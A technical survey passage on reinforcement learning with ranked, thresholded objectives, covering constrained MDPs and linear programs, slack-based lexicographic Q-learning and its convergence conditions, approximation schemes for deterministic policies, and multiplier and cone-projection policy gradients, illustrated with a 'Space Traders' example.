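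In McMillen's example, the team picks a strategy at every step. Balanced play has a 5% chance of scoring and a 5% chance of conceding. Offensive play raises these to 25% and 50%, and defensive play lowers them to 1% and 2%. A team one goal behind with one step left should attack, because this raises its chance of equalising from 5% to 25%. A team one goal ahead should defend. With three basic situations and 100 steps, the converted task has at most about 30,600 states, and working backwards from the end solves it exactly.

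That calculation requires the transition probabilities. For an unknown environment, McMillen used ordinary Q-learning on the original rewards and simulated the resulting policy to check whether it reached the target often enough. He notes that this may miss the policy with the best chance of success, since Q-learning maximizes the average reward.

### Several thresholds

If the driver's task is extended to several thresholds, the designer may not know which of them the agent can meet together. Tercan and Prabhu keep a separate remaining budget for each constrained objective. If any budget is negative at the end, the reward is λ times the most negative one, minus a large constant. The designer can then train the agent on the first few thresholds to test whether it can meet all of those thresholds at once.

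The designer has to find the longest list of thresholds, starting from the most important, that some policy can meet. A linear search tries the first threshold, then the first two, and so on. A binary search starts with a list of middle length, then tries a longer or shorter one depending on the result. With seven thresholds, a linear search may need seven training runs and a binary search needs three. Both work because adding a threshold never makes a task easier.

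The weak point is deciding when a run has failed. If the agent still misses the third threshold after a million episodes, there may be no policy that meets it, or the agent may not have found one yet. Tercan and Prabhu consider it very hard, if not impossible, to tell which. A designer who stops too early gives up on an objective the agent could have achieved. Tercan and Prabhu also suggest adding and removing thresholds during a single training run, but leave the details to future work.

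Finding the longest list does not fully solve the task either. If the agent cannot reach the fourth threshold, the thresholded order still requires it to get as close as possible before the later objectives count. Tercan and Prabhu's proposed reward skips this step and goes straight to the last objective.

### Ranked goals without thresholds

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) also reduces ranked goals to one reward. The goals are logical statements about an infinite run, such as "visit these four fields again and again" or "never enter a dangerous field". The agent maximises the probability of achieving the first goal, then the probability of the second among the policies that do best on the first, and so on.

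A small state machine for each goal records progress and becomes part of the state. The agent can exchange recorded progress for a small chance, each time, that the run ends with a reward. The reward is a weighted sum of the goals on which the agent has made progress.

The extended version, *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (2023), proves that suitable weights always exist. Let g be the smallest non-zero difference between two policies in their probability of achieving the same goal, counting only policies with one fixed action per state. The weights suffice if each goal weighs at least 1 + 1/g times as much as the next. If g is 0.01, the factor is 101, so with three goals the first weighs 10,201 times as much as the last. The agent cannot know g in an unfamiliar environment, so Hahn and colleagues set the weights by hand in their experiments, mostly using factors of 10 or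 20. On a 4 × 7 grid, a robot trained by Q-learning achieved its three goals with probabilities of 1, 0.75 and 0.25, which matches their analysis of the best policy.

Large weights work here because the first goal has no threshold. If the trader in Space Traders wanted the highest chance of success, II would be the best policy, and any weight above 90 on success would select it. With the threshold of 0.88, this approach fails because the best policy is DI, which no weights select.

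### A sequence of constrained problems

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximises one expected return while keeping others above fixed levels. This fits the SER criterion because the constraints apply to expected returns. Tercan and Prabhu observe that if some policy meets all the thresholds, the order of importance among the thresholded objectives no longer matters. The task can then be written as a single CMDP that fixes the thresholds as constraints and maximises the last objective.

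If the thresholds conflict, the designer can solve several CMDPs in turn. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) sets out such a sequence for objectives without thresholds. With thresholds it becomes:

1. Find the highest achievable expected return on the first objective, M₁.
2. For each later objective i, find the highest expected return M_i among policies whose return on every earlier objective j is at least min(τ_j, M_j).

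Later steps require only the threshold level if the agent can reach it, and the best achievable value otherwise. Each step therefore keeps exactly the policies that tie for best so far, and any solution of the last step is optimal under SER. With K objectives, this means solving K problems, with no search.

If the environment's probabilities are known and the policy may randomise, a linear program solves each CMDP exactly. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Here the unknowns are not the policy's probabilities but the visit counts x(s, a), the average number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. Without discounting, they must satisfy

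Σ_a x(s′, a) = start(s′) + Σ_(s,a) P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

for every state s′ that does not end the episode, and none of them may be negative. Here start(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The equation makes the number of visits to a state equal the number of arrivals. The expected return on objective i is the sum of x(s, a) r_i(s, a), where r_i(s, a) is the average reward, so the thresholds are linear constraints too. Dividing x(s, a) by the total number of visits to s gives the probability with which the policy should choose a.

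For Space Traders there are six unknowns, one for each route on each leg. The three counts at planet A add up to 1. Those at planet B add up to the chance of arriving there:

x(A, indirect) + 0.9 x(A, direct) + 0.85 x(A, teleport)

The best solution has x(A, teleport) = 0.8, x(A, indirect) = 0.2 and x(B, indirect) = 0.88, with the other counts at zero. The trader teleports out on 80% of trips, takes the indirect route out on the rest, and always returns by the indirect route. The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 = 0.88, which equals the threshold. The mean time is 0.2 × 12 + 0.88 × 10 = 11.2, compared with 14.5 for DI.

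The policy needs little randomisation. If a linear program of this kind has a solution, it has one in which the number of non-zero counts is at most the number of states plus the number of thresholds. With one threshold, the policy therefore has to randomise in at most one state, and only between two actions. In Space Traders, that state is planet A.

A linear program solver can also establish that no policy meets a set of thresholds, whereas a failed training run leaves this in doubt. Unlike Q-learning, however, the linear program needs the transition probabilities. There are also learning algorithms for CMDPs, many of which use Lagrange multipliers, adjustable penalties explained in a later section.

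*Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) goes in the opposite direction, starting from a CMDP and solving it with thresholded lexicographic comparisons. The method is conservative because it checks the constraints from every possible starting state instead of on average over them. If an agent starts 5% of its episodes in a state from which no policy can meet the threshold, the average may still meet it, but the stricter problem has no solution.

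### Why deterministic policies are harder

A randomised policy may be unacceptable in practice. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies are more predictable and make it easier for several agents to coordinate.

An ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a constrained one may not. Finding the best deterministic policy under a constraint is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. McMahan credits the hardness result for constraints on averages to Feinberg in 2000.

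The difficulty appears in the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a CMDP in which the agent takes or leaves one item at a time. Suppose the limit is 10 and there are three items, one of weight 6 and value 7 and two of weight 5 and value 5. A randomised policy can always take the first item and take one of the others with probability 0.8, for an average weight of 10 and an average value of 11. The best deterministic policy leaves the first item and takes the other two, for a value of 10.

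Rounding the randomised solution does not give this answer, because the randomised solution always takes the item that the deterministic policy should leave. Rounding also fails for Space Traders, where the linear program's solution mixes II and TI and never uses the direct outward route, which is part of DI. Checking every policy is practical when there are nine, but a task with 50 states and three actions in each has about 7 × 10²³ policies.

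Finding a deterministic policy that meets two or more constraints is NP-hard, so a designer with two thresholds faces a hard problem even before considering the last objective.

### Passing a budget forward

McMahan's approximation schemes deal directly with the error that TLQ makes in Space Traders. The 2025 version adds an artificial budget b to the state, which limits the average cost from that point on. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to each state that might follow. If c(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action and b(s′) the budget assigned to the next state s′, the choice must satisfy

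c(s, a) + Σ_(s′) P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b

In Space Traders, the cost can be defined as the chance of failure. The trader then leaves planet A with a budget of 0.12, because 88% of trips must succeed.

- The indirect route has no risk, so the full 0.12 remains at planet B. The direct return has a 0.1 chance of failure and fits the budget, so the trader takes it. The result is ID, with a mean time of 19.9.
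- The direct route uses 0.1. The remaining 0.02 covers the 90% of trips that reach B, which gives a budget of 0.02 / 0.9, or about 0.022, there. Only the indirect return fits. The result is DI, with a mean time of 14.5.
- The teleporter has a 0.15 chance of failure, which exceeds the budget.

The trader now finds DI because the budget at B, unlike the accumulated reward, reflects the risk taken on the way there. The agent also needs no reward signal after deployment, since it can look up each new budget from the state it reaches.

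The cost lies in dividing the budget. If an action can lead to many states, choosing a budget for each of them is as hard as the knapsack problem. McMahan considers the next states one at a time and rounds the running totals to a grid, so that the number of cases stays manageable. The 2024 scheme applies the same idea to the value of the main objective instead of the cost. As a result, its rounding errors reduce the value and leave the constraint intact, while those of the 2025 scheme relax the constraints and leave the value intact. For a permitted error ε, the results are:

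| Policies allowed | Constraints on averages | Exact solution | What approximation can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | Any number | Polynomial time | Not needed |
| Deterministic | One | NP-hard | Meets the constraint and loses at most ε in value |
| Deterministic | A fixed number, two or more | NP-hard, even to meet them all | Loses no value and misses each constraint by at most ε |
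| Deterministic | A number that grows with the task | NP-hard, even to meet them all | NP-hard even to come within ε of meeting them |

The two guarantees for deterministic policies hold when episodes have a fixed length and rewards or costs are not too large. In Space Traders, DI is the fastest deterministic policy that reaches the success threshold of 0.88, and the next fastest is 5.4 units slower, so the 2024 scheme is guaranteed to return DI for any ε below 5.4. The highest success rate below the threshold is 0.85, so the 2025 scheme is guaranteed to return DI for any ε below 0.03.

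A polynomial-time scheme can still take very long to run. With H steps, S states, A actions and rewards of at most r, the bound for the 2024 scheme is of order H⁷S⁵A r³/ε³. For a grid of 25 cells with four actions, 20 steps, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The 2025 bound for two constraints with costs of a similar size is about 3 × 10³⁷. These are worst-case limits, and McMahan leaves open whether a faster scheme exists. In his small test on knapsack problems, the 2025 scheme ran faster than a textbook approximation and almost always kept within the weight limit.

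The 2025 scheme also covers some requirements on individual episodes. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a vehicle that must never run out of fuel, must keep its average carbon emissions low and must limit the risk of wear and tear. The fuel limit must hold throughout every journey. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that finding policies under such limits can be hard, but that relaxing the limits slightly makes an efficient solution possible.

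All these schemes assume that the transition probabilities are known. An agent could estimate them from experience first, but errors near the threshold would still matter. In Space Traders, DI's success rate is only 0.02 above the threshold of 0.88. After 900 direct flights, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 0.01, so the estimate still has about a 2% chance of falling below the threshold, which would make the planner reject DI.

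## Convergence proofs for Q-learning with a small slack

Another repair keeps Q-learning but replaces the fixed threshold with a slack, which is how far the agent may fall short of the best it could do. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a traveller who accepts a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest one. Researchers have proved convergence for methods with slack, first in planning and later in Q-learning. But for Q-learning, the proof that the policy is optimal requires a slack so small that only ties fall within it, and the agent then solves a different problem from the one TLQ addresses.

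### Planning with slack

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) introduced slack for planning problems with known transition probabilities. Its example is a car that can drive itself only on main roads. The planner puts travel time first when the driver is alert and fatigue first when the driver is tired. It may increase the expected travel time by up to 10 seconds to make more use of roads where the car can drive itself.

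Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, handles one objective at a time:

1. Compute the values Q₁ for the most important objective by repeated Bellman updates over all actions.
2. In each state, keep the actions whose Q₁ is within η₁ of the best.
3. Compute Q₂ in the same way, using only the actions that remain.
4. Filter again with η₂, and continue to the last objective.

Each stage starts after the previous one has converged, so its set of available actions no longer changes. This makes the stage an ordinary planning problem with fewer actions, and its update is a contraction. That is enough to prove convergence when the order of objectives is the same in every state. If the order varies, as it does for the tired driver, the proof also needs an assumption about which group of states converges first.

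The number η limits the loss from a single action, while the designer cares about the total loss, δ. An agent that gives up η at every step loses at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ)

Wray and colleagues set η = (1 − γ)δ, which keeps the value of each objective within δ of the best value that the earlier filters allow.

### Why the safe slack is too tight

With a discount factor of 0.99, a total slack of 10 seconds leaves 0.1 seconds per decision. The planner must reject a turn that adds 2 seconds, even if the driver would make only one such turn and the car could then drive itself the rest of the way. The rule is designed for an agent that could use its full allowance at every step, which few useful policies do.

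Filtering actions in each state can give results on the second objective that are arbitrarily worse than those of the best policy within the total slack. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) credit this finding to a 2015 paper by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*.

Space Traders shows the difficulty on a small scale. The best possible success rate is 1, so the threshold of 0.88 corresponds to a total slack of 0.12. There are two decisions and no discounting, so the safe share is 0.06 per leg. On either leg, the direct route lowers the success rate by 0.1, so the planner rejects it and returns II. Larger shares give these results:

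| Slack per leg | Policy | Mean success | Mean time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | II | 1.0 | −22 |
| At least 0.1 but below 0.15 | DD | 0.81 | −12.61 |
| 0.15 or more | TT | 0.7225 | 0 |

No single slack value leads to DI. A slack of 0.1 at planet A and 0.05 at planet B would, but the designer would have to know on which leg to take the risk before choosing those numbers.

Wray and colleagues note that users can relax the safe bound in practice. Tercan and Prabhu consider safe slacks generally too tight to express what a user wants. They report that Pineda and colleagues reached a similar view, that ignoring the bound gives up the guarantee but the algorithm may still be useful.

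Miura and colleagues compared this kind of local filtering with exact solutions. In a simulated rescue, where a vehicle had to find a survivor quickly and then save fuel, the results of local filtering jumped as the slack per action increased. The exact method balanced time and fuel more finely. On one simulated racetrack, local filtering traded no time for gains in the two lesser objectives, though its values for those objectives were close to the exact ones.

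The exact method solves a sequence of CMDPs like the one in the previous section, except that each constraint's threshold is now the best achievable value minus the slack. Every problem in the sequence has a solution, because the solution to the previous one meets all its constraints. As with other CMDPs, the best policy may have to be stochastic.

### Why an agent can learn strict priority state by state

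The difficulty does not arise if the first objective has absolute priority, with no threshold or slack. The agent then maximises the first expected return and uses the second only to choose among policies that tie on the first.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain what makes this order suitable for step-by-step decisions. Two of the conditions they place on preferences matter here:

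- Memorylessness: past events do not change how the agent ranks possible futures.
- Independence: if the agent prefers one gamble to another, it still does after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

They prove that preferences which meet both conditions, and are also complete and transitive, amount to a strict lexicographic comparison of vectors. The vectors obey a recursive equation, so the agent can work out the value of a sequence one event at a time. With ordinary discounting, the value *u* of an event *e* followed by a future *h* is

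u(e, h) = r(e) + γ u(h)

Thresholds violate both conditions. Memorylessness fails in Deep Sea Treasure, where the best move depends on how many steps the submarine has already used. Independence fails at planet B in Space Traders, where the direct route home ranks higher on its own, but the indirect route ranks higher once failed outbound trips are mixed in. Under strict priority, neither the steps already used nor the failed trips would change the ranking.

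This also explains why the augmented state works for ESR but not for SER. Under ESR, the agent applies the thresholds to each episode's return before averaging, so independence holds and only memorylessness fails. Adding the accumulated reward to the state restores memorylessness. Under SER, independence also fails, and recording the current episode cannot restore it.

A slack can make the comparison intransitive. If the slack is 0.06, then 10 counts as equal to 9.95, and 9.95 as equal to 9.9, but 10 still counts as greater than 9.9. This problem goes away if the slack is smaller than every real difference.

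### The learning rule and its theorem

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a learning algorithm for strict priority. It has one table per objective and, unlike lexicographic value iteration, updates all the tables at once. Let σ be the slack and A_i(s) the set of actions still available when the agent considers objective *i*. A₁(s) contains every action, and

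A_(i+1)(s) = { a in A_i(s) : Q_i(s, a) ≥ max_b Q_i(s, b) − σ }

where *b* ranges over A_i(s). The update is

Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a) + α [ r_i + γ_i max_b Q_i(s′, b) ]

where *b* ranges over A_i(s′). To act, the agent filters the actions through all the objectives and picks one of the survivors at random. Sometimes it explores by picking any action, and it does so less and less often.

Suppose three actions have estimated values of 1, 0.98 and 0.6 on the first objective, and 2, 7 and 50 on the second. With a slack of 0.05, the agent keeps the first two actions and picks the second, which has the higher value on the second objective. Skalse and colleagues describe the 1998 algorithm of Gábor and colleagues as the special case with zero slack. This is true only of the 1998 algorithm without its clipping at thresholds, because the rule of Skalse and colleagues has no clipping.

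Their Theorem 1 states that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. The rewards are bounded.
3. All discount factors are below 1, or every policy reaches an end state with probability one.
4. For every state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/n at the n-th visit qualifies. The agent must therefore try every action in every state infinitely often.
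5. The slack is above zero but smaller than the gap between the true values of any two different actions in the same state, for every objective.

The theorem also covers SARSA, which uses the value of the action the agent takes next, and Expected SARSA, which uses the average value of the actions it might take. Theorem 2 extends the result to Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables per objective and uses one to choose the next action and the other to evaluate it.

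Like Gábor and colleagues' earlier sketch, the proof treats one objective at a time, but it uses the slack to handle ties. The first objective's Q-table converges as in ordinary Q-learning. Suppose two actions tie at 1, a third is worth 0.9, and the slack is 0.04. Once every estimate is within 0.02 of its true value, the estimates for the tied actions differ by at most 0.04, so the agent keeps both. The third trails by at least 0.06, so the agent rejects it. From then on, the agent always has the right set of actions for the second objective, and the same argument applies to each later objective. Earlier updates may have used the wrong set, but their influence fades as learning continues. Without a slack, random errors can keep reordering two tied actions, so the set of acceptable actions may never settle.

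Skalse and colleagues also tested how learning time grows with the number of objectives, using random problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions, and found that it grew less than proportionally. They measured learning time by when each agent's average reward became stable, which does not show whether the final policy was optimal.

### The fifth condition and ties

Read literally, condition 5 requires that no two actions in a state have the same true value on the first objective. One action in each state is then strictly best and the agent must take it, so the second objective has no effect.

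Space Traders meets the theorem's condition as stated. The smallest gap between action values is 0.05, so a slack of 0.02 qualifies. By the theorem, the agent then learns II, the policy with the highest success rate, regardless of the time reward.

A second objective affects the agent's choice only when actions tie on the first. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that puts safety before reward. From one starting state, going left is safer, so the agent goes left and gives up a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the higher reward.

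Skalse and colleagues clearly meant to allow ties. In their appendix, they discuss two actions with equal true values and warn that the agent may wrongly reject one of them if the slack shrinks too quickly. Condition 5 is therefore best read as requiring the slack to be smaller than the smallest *non-zero* gap. The proof still works with this reading, as the example of the tied actions shows.

The designer still has to choose a slack without knowing the gap, which depends on the values the agent is trying to learn. Skalse and colleagues call the condition quite strong and say the upper limit is generally unknown in advance. Their general version lets the slack vary with the state, the objective, the time and the current estimates. For instance, a designer who doesn't know the scale of the rewards could set the slack to a fixed percentage of the best estimate.

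The slack can also fall towards zero, but it must fall more slowly than the errors in the estimates. The error in a simple average of *n* observations shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a slack of 1/n would soon be too small. After 10,000 observations, the error would be around 0.01 and the slack 0.0001. A slack of 1/n^(1/4) would still be 0.1. Skalse and colleagues expect slow decay to work in practice. They also conjecture that tying the slack to how fast the estimates change could give a formal guarantee, but they did not pursue this.

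Planners use small slacks for a similar purpose. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps every action whose value is within a small margin of the best at each stage, because several may be optimal or very close to it.

### What holds for any slack

Skalse and colleagues prove a weaker result that drops condition 5. For any positive slack σ and discount factor γ below 1, the agent eventually loses at most σ/(1 − γ) on the first objective, and at most the same amount on the second, compared with a lexicographically optimal policy. With a slack of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the agent could lose up to a tenth of it. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require a slack of 0.001.

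The loss can be this large. Suppose a state has two actions, one that gives a reward of 0.1 on the first objective at every step and one that gives none. Their true values are 10 and 9.9, because the value of the unrewarded action is calculated as if the agent returns to the rewarded one at the next step. The difference is within the slack, so if the unrewarded action is better on the second objective, the agent takes it every time. It then receives no reward on the first objective, even though the action's value in its table is still 9.9.

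The published proof is only a sketch. Its first step is that the slack does not affect the first table, which is true for lexicographic Q-learning. But SARSA learns the value of the policy the agent follows, which depends on the slack. In the example, SARSA's values would be 0.1 and 0. The sketch does not show how the argument carries over to SARSA.

The loss on the third and lower objectives is unbounded. Suppose the slack is 0.1 and two actions are worth (10, 5, 100) and (9.95, 5.5, 0). Under strict priority, the first action is optimal. With the slack, both actions pass on the first objective and the second action is better on the second, so the agent chooses it and loses 100 on the third, and it would make the same choice if the 100 were a million.

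The policy may also fail to converge if an action's value is below the best action's by exactly the slack, because small errors can keep moving that action in and out of the acceptable set. Skalse and colleagues think this is unlikely, but TLQ has the same sensitivity at a threshold.

### Strict priority in place of thresholds

Tercan and Prabhu object that the very small slack confines the method to strict lexicographic order. The agent cannot treat all values above a level as equal, so the paper does not answer their question about thresholded objectives. *LPPG-RL* (2025) still calls it a "unified thresholded framework". The method is thresholded only in the sense that the agent compares each action's value with a moving level, the best current estimate minus the slack.

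The objection is correct. Skalse and colleagues point out, however, that strict priority is useful when a designer wants a policy to be as safe as possible but doesn't know what level of safety is achievable. A fixed threshold could then be impossible to meet or needlessly low. But under strict priority, any gain on the first objective, however small, justifies any loss on the second. In Space Traders, it raises the success rate from DI's 0.9 to 1 but increases the time from 14.5 to 22 units, even though the trader needed a success rate of only 0.88.

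Ding and colleagues describe the work as addressing ESR rather than SER, but its definitions rank policies by their expected returns, which suggests SER. The distinction matters when a designer adds thresholds, but not under strict priority, where there is no clipping and policies rank the same whether returns are averaged before or after the comparison.

Under ESR, a designer can bring thresholds back by combining this algorithm with the augmented state. In Deep Sea Treasure, the state would include the number of steps used. The reward for the first objective would be zero until the end of the episode, then −16 for a trip of up to 16 steps and minus the number of steps for a longer one. All trips within the limit would tie exactly, and the agent would choose between them by the value of the treasure. Without discounting, every true value is a whole number, so a slack of 0.5 satisfies condition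 5 in its sensible reading. Episodes would also need a maximum length to satisfy condition 3. Theorem 1 then applies, and the agent learns to collect the most valuable treasure it can reach within 16 steps. In Space Traders, the same construction leads to II, the best policy under ESR, rather than DI.

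## Searching over whole policies: multipliers and projected gradients

TLQ goes wrong in Space Traders because it decides each leg of the trip separately. Another group of repairs adjusts the whole policy at once, using policy gradients. The policy depends on adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and the agent changes θ in the direction that raises the policy's average return. Three algorithms adapt this method to ranked objectives. Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm keeps the thresholds, while Skalse and colleagues' algorithm and the one in *LPPG-RL* give the more important objective strict priority.

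### Judging a policy from the start state

Under SER, the thresholds apply to J_i(θ), the policy's expected return on objective i from the start of an episode. Suppose the trader follows DI and considers switching to the direct route home. TLQ would accept the change because it evaluates only the return leg. A policy search compares DI's success rate of 0.9 with DD's 0.81 and rejects the change. Both rates already include the risk on the outward leg, so planet B does not need its own threshold of 0.978. Tercan and Prabhu list this as an advantage of policy gradients, since value-based methods may need a different threshold in each state.

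Each J_i is an ordinary expected return, so the agent can estimate its gradient with the standard formula. Without discounting, this is

∇J_i(θ) = E[ Σ_t G_(i,t) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action taken at step t, and G_(i,t) is the return on objective i from that step onwards. The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to θ. Under this formula, the agent makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. The REINFORCE algorithm estimates the formula from complete episodes. Actor-critic algorithms reduce the noise by using a second learned function, the critic, to estimate returns. Neither needs a Bellman equation for the thresholded order, because that order matters only when the agent combines the gradients.

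During training the policy must choose routes at random, so that the search can adjust their probabilities gradually. The trader can then move away from ID, TLQ's usual mistake, in small steps. Suppose it teleports on 10% of outward trips and takes the indirect route home on 20% of returns. Its success rate rises from 0.9 to 0.906, and its mean time falls from 19.9 to 19.0. Both objectives improve, so a gradient search does not get stuck at ID.

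It does not stop at DI either, because the linear program's mixture of II and TI does better. If the designer needs a deterministic policy and keeps only the mixture's most likely action on each leg, the result is TI, which misses the threshold.

### Multipliers at separate speeds

Skalse and colleagues also solve a sequence of constrained problems, but by policy gradients. Once the agent has raised J₁ to its maximum, k₁, it maximises J₂ while keeping J₁ at or above k₁ − σ, where σ is a small slack. To do this, it adds a penalty for falling short:

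L(θ, λ) = J₂(θ) + λ ( J₁(θ) − k₁ + σ )

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how much a unit of J₁ counts relative to a unit of J₂. The agent alternates between two updates:

1. Move θ in the direction ∇J₂ + λ∇J₁, which raises L.
2. Raise λ if J₁ is below k₁ − σ and lower it if J₁ is above, but never let it fall below zero.

For a third objective, the agent uses multipliers to protect both J₁ and J₂, and so on down the list.

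The agent could solve these problems one after another, but Skalse and colleagues warn that this may be slow and need a lot of experience. Their algorithm works on all of them at once, at different speeds. The critics learn fastest, followed by the policy updates for objective 1, the multipliers that protect objective 1, the policy updates for objective 2, and so on. Each learning rate must become negligible compared with the next faster one. For example, rates of 1/t^0.7 and 1/t^0.9 for the two policy updates differ by a factor of about 16 after a million steps, and the factor keeps growing. Each slow update can therefore be analysed as if the faster ones had finished.

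In practice, this amounts to following a weighted sum of the gradients, with weights that change during training. If β_i is the learning rate for objective i, its weight is

c_i = β_i + λ_i ( β_(i+1) + … + β_m )

where m is the number of objectives. The algorithm can therefore run on top of an existing policy gradient method with little extra computation.

In Space Traders, for example, if the slack stays at 0.12, the trader must keep its success rate at 0.88 or more. At λ = 90, II and TI tie for the best score. Slightly below 90, TI is best, but its success rate is too low, so the multiplier rises. Above 90, II is best and exceeds the required success rate, so the multiplier falls. It settles around 90, which is the correct value. At that value, however, every mixture of II and TI has the same score, so the score doesn't favor the mixture that just meets the requirement. The policy may keep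 swinging between II and TI.

This is less of a problem under strict priority. Skalse and colleagues let the slack shrink towards zero, so II's success exceeds the requirement by less and less, and the multiplier falls ever more slowly while the trader uses II. A designer could add a threshold τ₁ by replacing k₁ with the smaller of k₁ and τ₁, but the swinging would then return. Skalse and colleagues give no theorem for that version.

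### Local and global guarantees

By Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues, the multiplier method converges to a lexicographic local optimum if the single-objective algorithm on which it runs converges to a local optimum. The same holds for global optima. In both cases there may be an error, which depends on how well the policy and critics can represent the right functions. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a policy that varies smoothly with θ, and critics that converge when the policy stays fixed.

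Two corollaries apply this to specific algorithms.

| | Lexicographic actor-critic | Lexicographic PPO |
|---|---|---|
| States | Finitely many | May be continuous, within a bounded region |
| Actions | Finitely many | Finitely many |
| Critic | Linear, with independent features | Two-layer neural network |
| Result | Local optimum, up to an error | Global optimum, up to an error |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far the policy changes in each update. The corollary covers the version that penalises changes in the action probabilities. It assumes that the critic network can represent the true values and that the agent samples states in proportion to how often the policy visits them, with discounting. The error disappears only as the networks become infinitely wide, and the penalty must also be strong enough. Because both corollaries assume finitely many actions, neither covers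 a robot that can apply any amount of torque to a joint.

The actor-critic result also requires that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. Its guarantee is only local, which matters more when objectives are ranked. Suppose an agent settles on a nearby goal worth 5 and never learns to reach a distant one worth 10. The method then optimizes objective 2 while still requiring the agent to reach the nearby goal, so it may sacrifice a great deal on objective 2 to protect a poor result on objective 1.

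The proof works through the objectives in order. At each stage, it treats the faster updates as converged and the slower ones as fixed. The positive slack ensures that some policy satisfies the constraints by a margin, which is Slater's condition. An earlier theorem about constrained reinforcement learning then bounds the difference between solving the penalised problem and solving the original one.

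Skalse and colleagues argue that each J_i is invex, which means that every point with zero gradient is an optimum, and that a weighted sum of the objectives is therefore invex too. But a weighted sum of invex functions is not always invex, so this step needs more support than the paper gives it. If all the objectives share a discount factor, the step can be justified because a weighted sum of returns is then the return for a weighted sum of rewards, and the single-objective result applies directly. The paper also allows different discount factors, which this argument does not cover.

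### Projecting onto cones

Tercan and Prabhu use geometry instead of multipliers. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of J₁ and J₂. A tiny step raises J₁ if its direction is less than 90° from g₁, and lowers J₁ if it is more than 90° away. An agent that has met its threshold on J₁ could therefore follow g₂, or, if g₂ is more than 90° from g₁, the direction closest to g₂ that is at 90° to g₁. The directions within 90° of g₁ form a half-space, and Tercan and Prabhu credit the use of half-spaces to Uchibe and Doya in 2008.

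A direction at exactly 90° is safe only for an infinitely small step. On a hill with circular contour lines, for example, walking in a straight line at right angles to the slope leads downhill. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require an angle of at most 90° − Δ, where the designer chooses Δ. The allowed directions form a cone around g₁, which they call a hypercone because θ usually has many dimensions.

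If φ is the angle between g₁ and g₂, and g₂ lies outside the cone, its projection is

d = (cos Δ / sin φ) sin(Δ + φ) [ g₂ + g₁ (|g₂| / |g₁|) (sin φ tan Δ − cos φ) ]

where |g| is the length of g. The nearest vector in the cone always lies in the plane of g₁ and g₂, so two-dimensional trigonometry is enough to derive the formula. The result has length |g₂| sin(Δ + φ) and lies on the edge of the cone. When Δ is zero, the formula reduces to the half-space projection, g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₁|²) g₁, where g₁·g₂ is the dot product.

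The full algorithm handles any number of objectives:

1. Find the most important objective that is below its threshold. If all thresholds are met, use the last objective.
2. Start with the gradient of that objective.
3. Go through the more important objectives in order. Whenever the direction lies outside an objective's cone, project it onto that cone.
4. Check the final direction against all the cones, including one around the gradient of the current objective. If it fails, return no direction.
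5. Otherwise, take a step in that direction.

The printed version of step 4 requires an angle strictly smaller than 90° − Δ. A direction projected onto the edge of a cone has exactly that angle and would fail, so the test should allow equality.

An optional rule ignores any objective that exceeds its threshold by more than a chosen buffer, so the agent can give up some of the surplus. Tercan and Prabhu tried this on a pair of simple functions, with a threshold of −0.5 on the first. Without the rule, the first function ended at −0.450 and the second at −0.580. With it, they ended at −0.496 and −0.554, after a zigzag path along the threshold. Both runs ended well short of the best solution, in which the second function reaches about −0.438 while the first still meets its threshold.

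### What Proposition 5.1 proves

Proposition 5.1 of Tercan and Prabhu assumes that every objective is concave and L-smooth. A function is concave if its value midway between any two points is at least the average of its values at those points. It is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Under these assumptions, if the steps are small enough, each step raises the current objective without lowering any more important one, until the current objective reaches its maximum or no direction lies in all the cones. In the second case, the agent can stop while a better policy exists, because the remaining directions of improvement are too close to ones that would lower a more important objective.

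Returns are not generally concave in the policy. Suppose the trader in Space Traders chooses between the indirect route and the teleporter on each leg. It succeeds 72.25% of the time if it always teleports and 100% of the time if it never does. The average of these two rates is 86.1%, but a trader that teleports with probability one half on each leg succeeds only 85.6% of the time. The success rate is the product of the success probabilities on the two legs, and such a product need not be concave.

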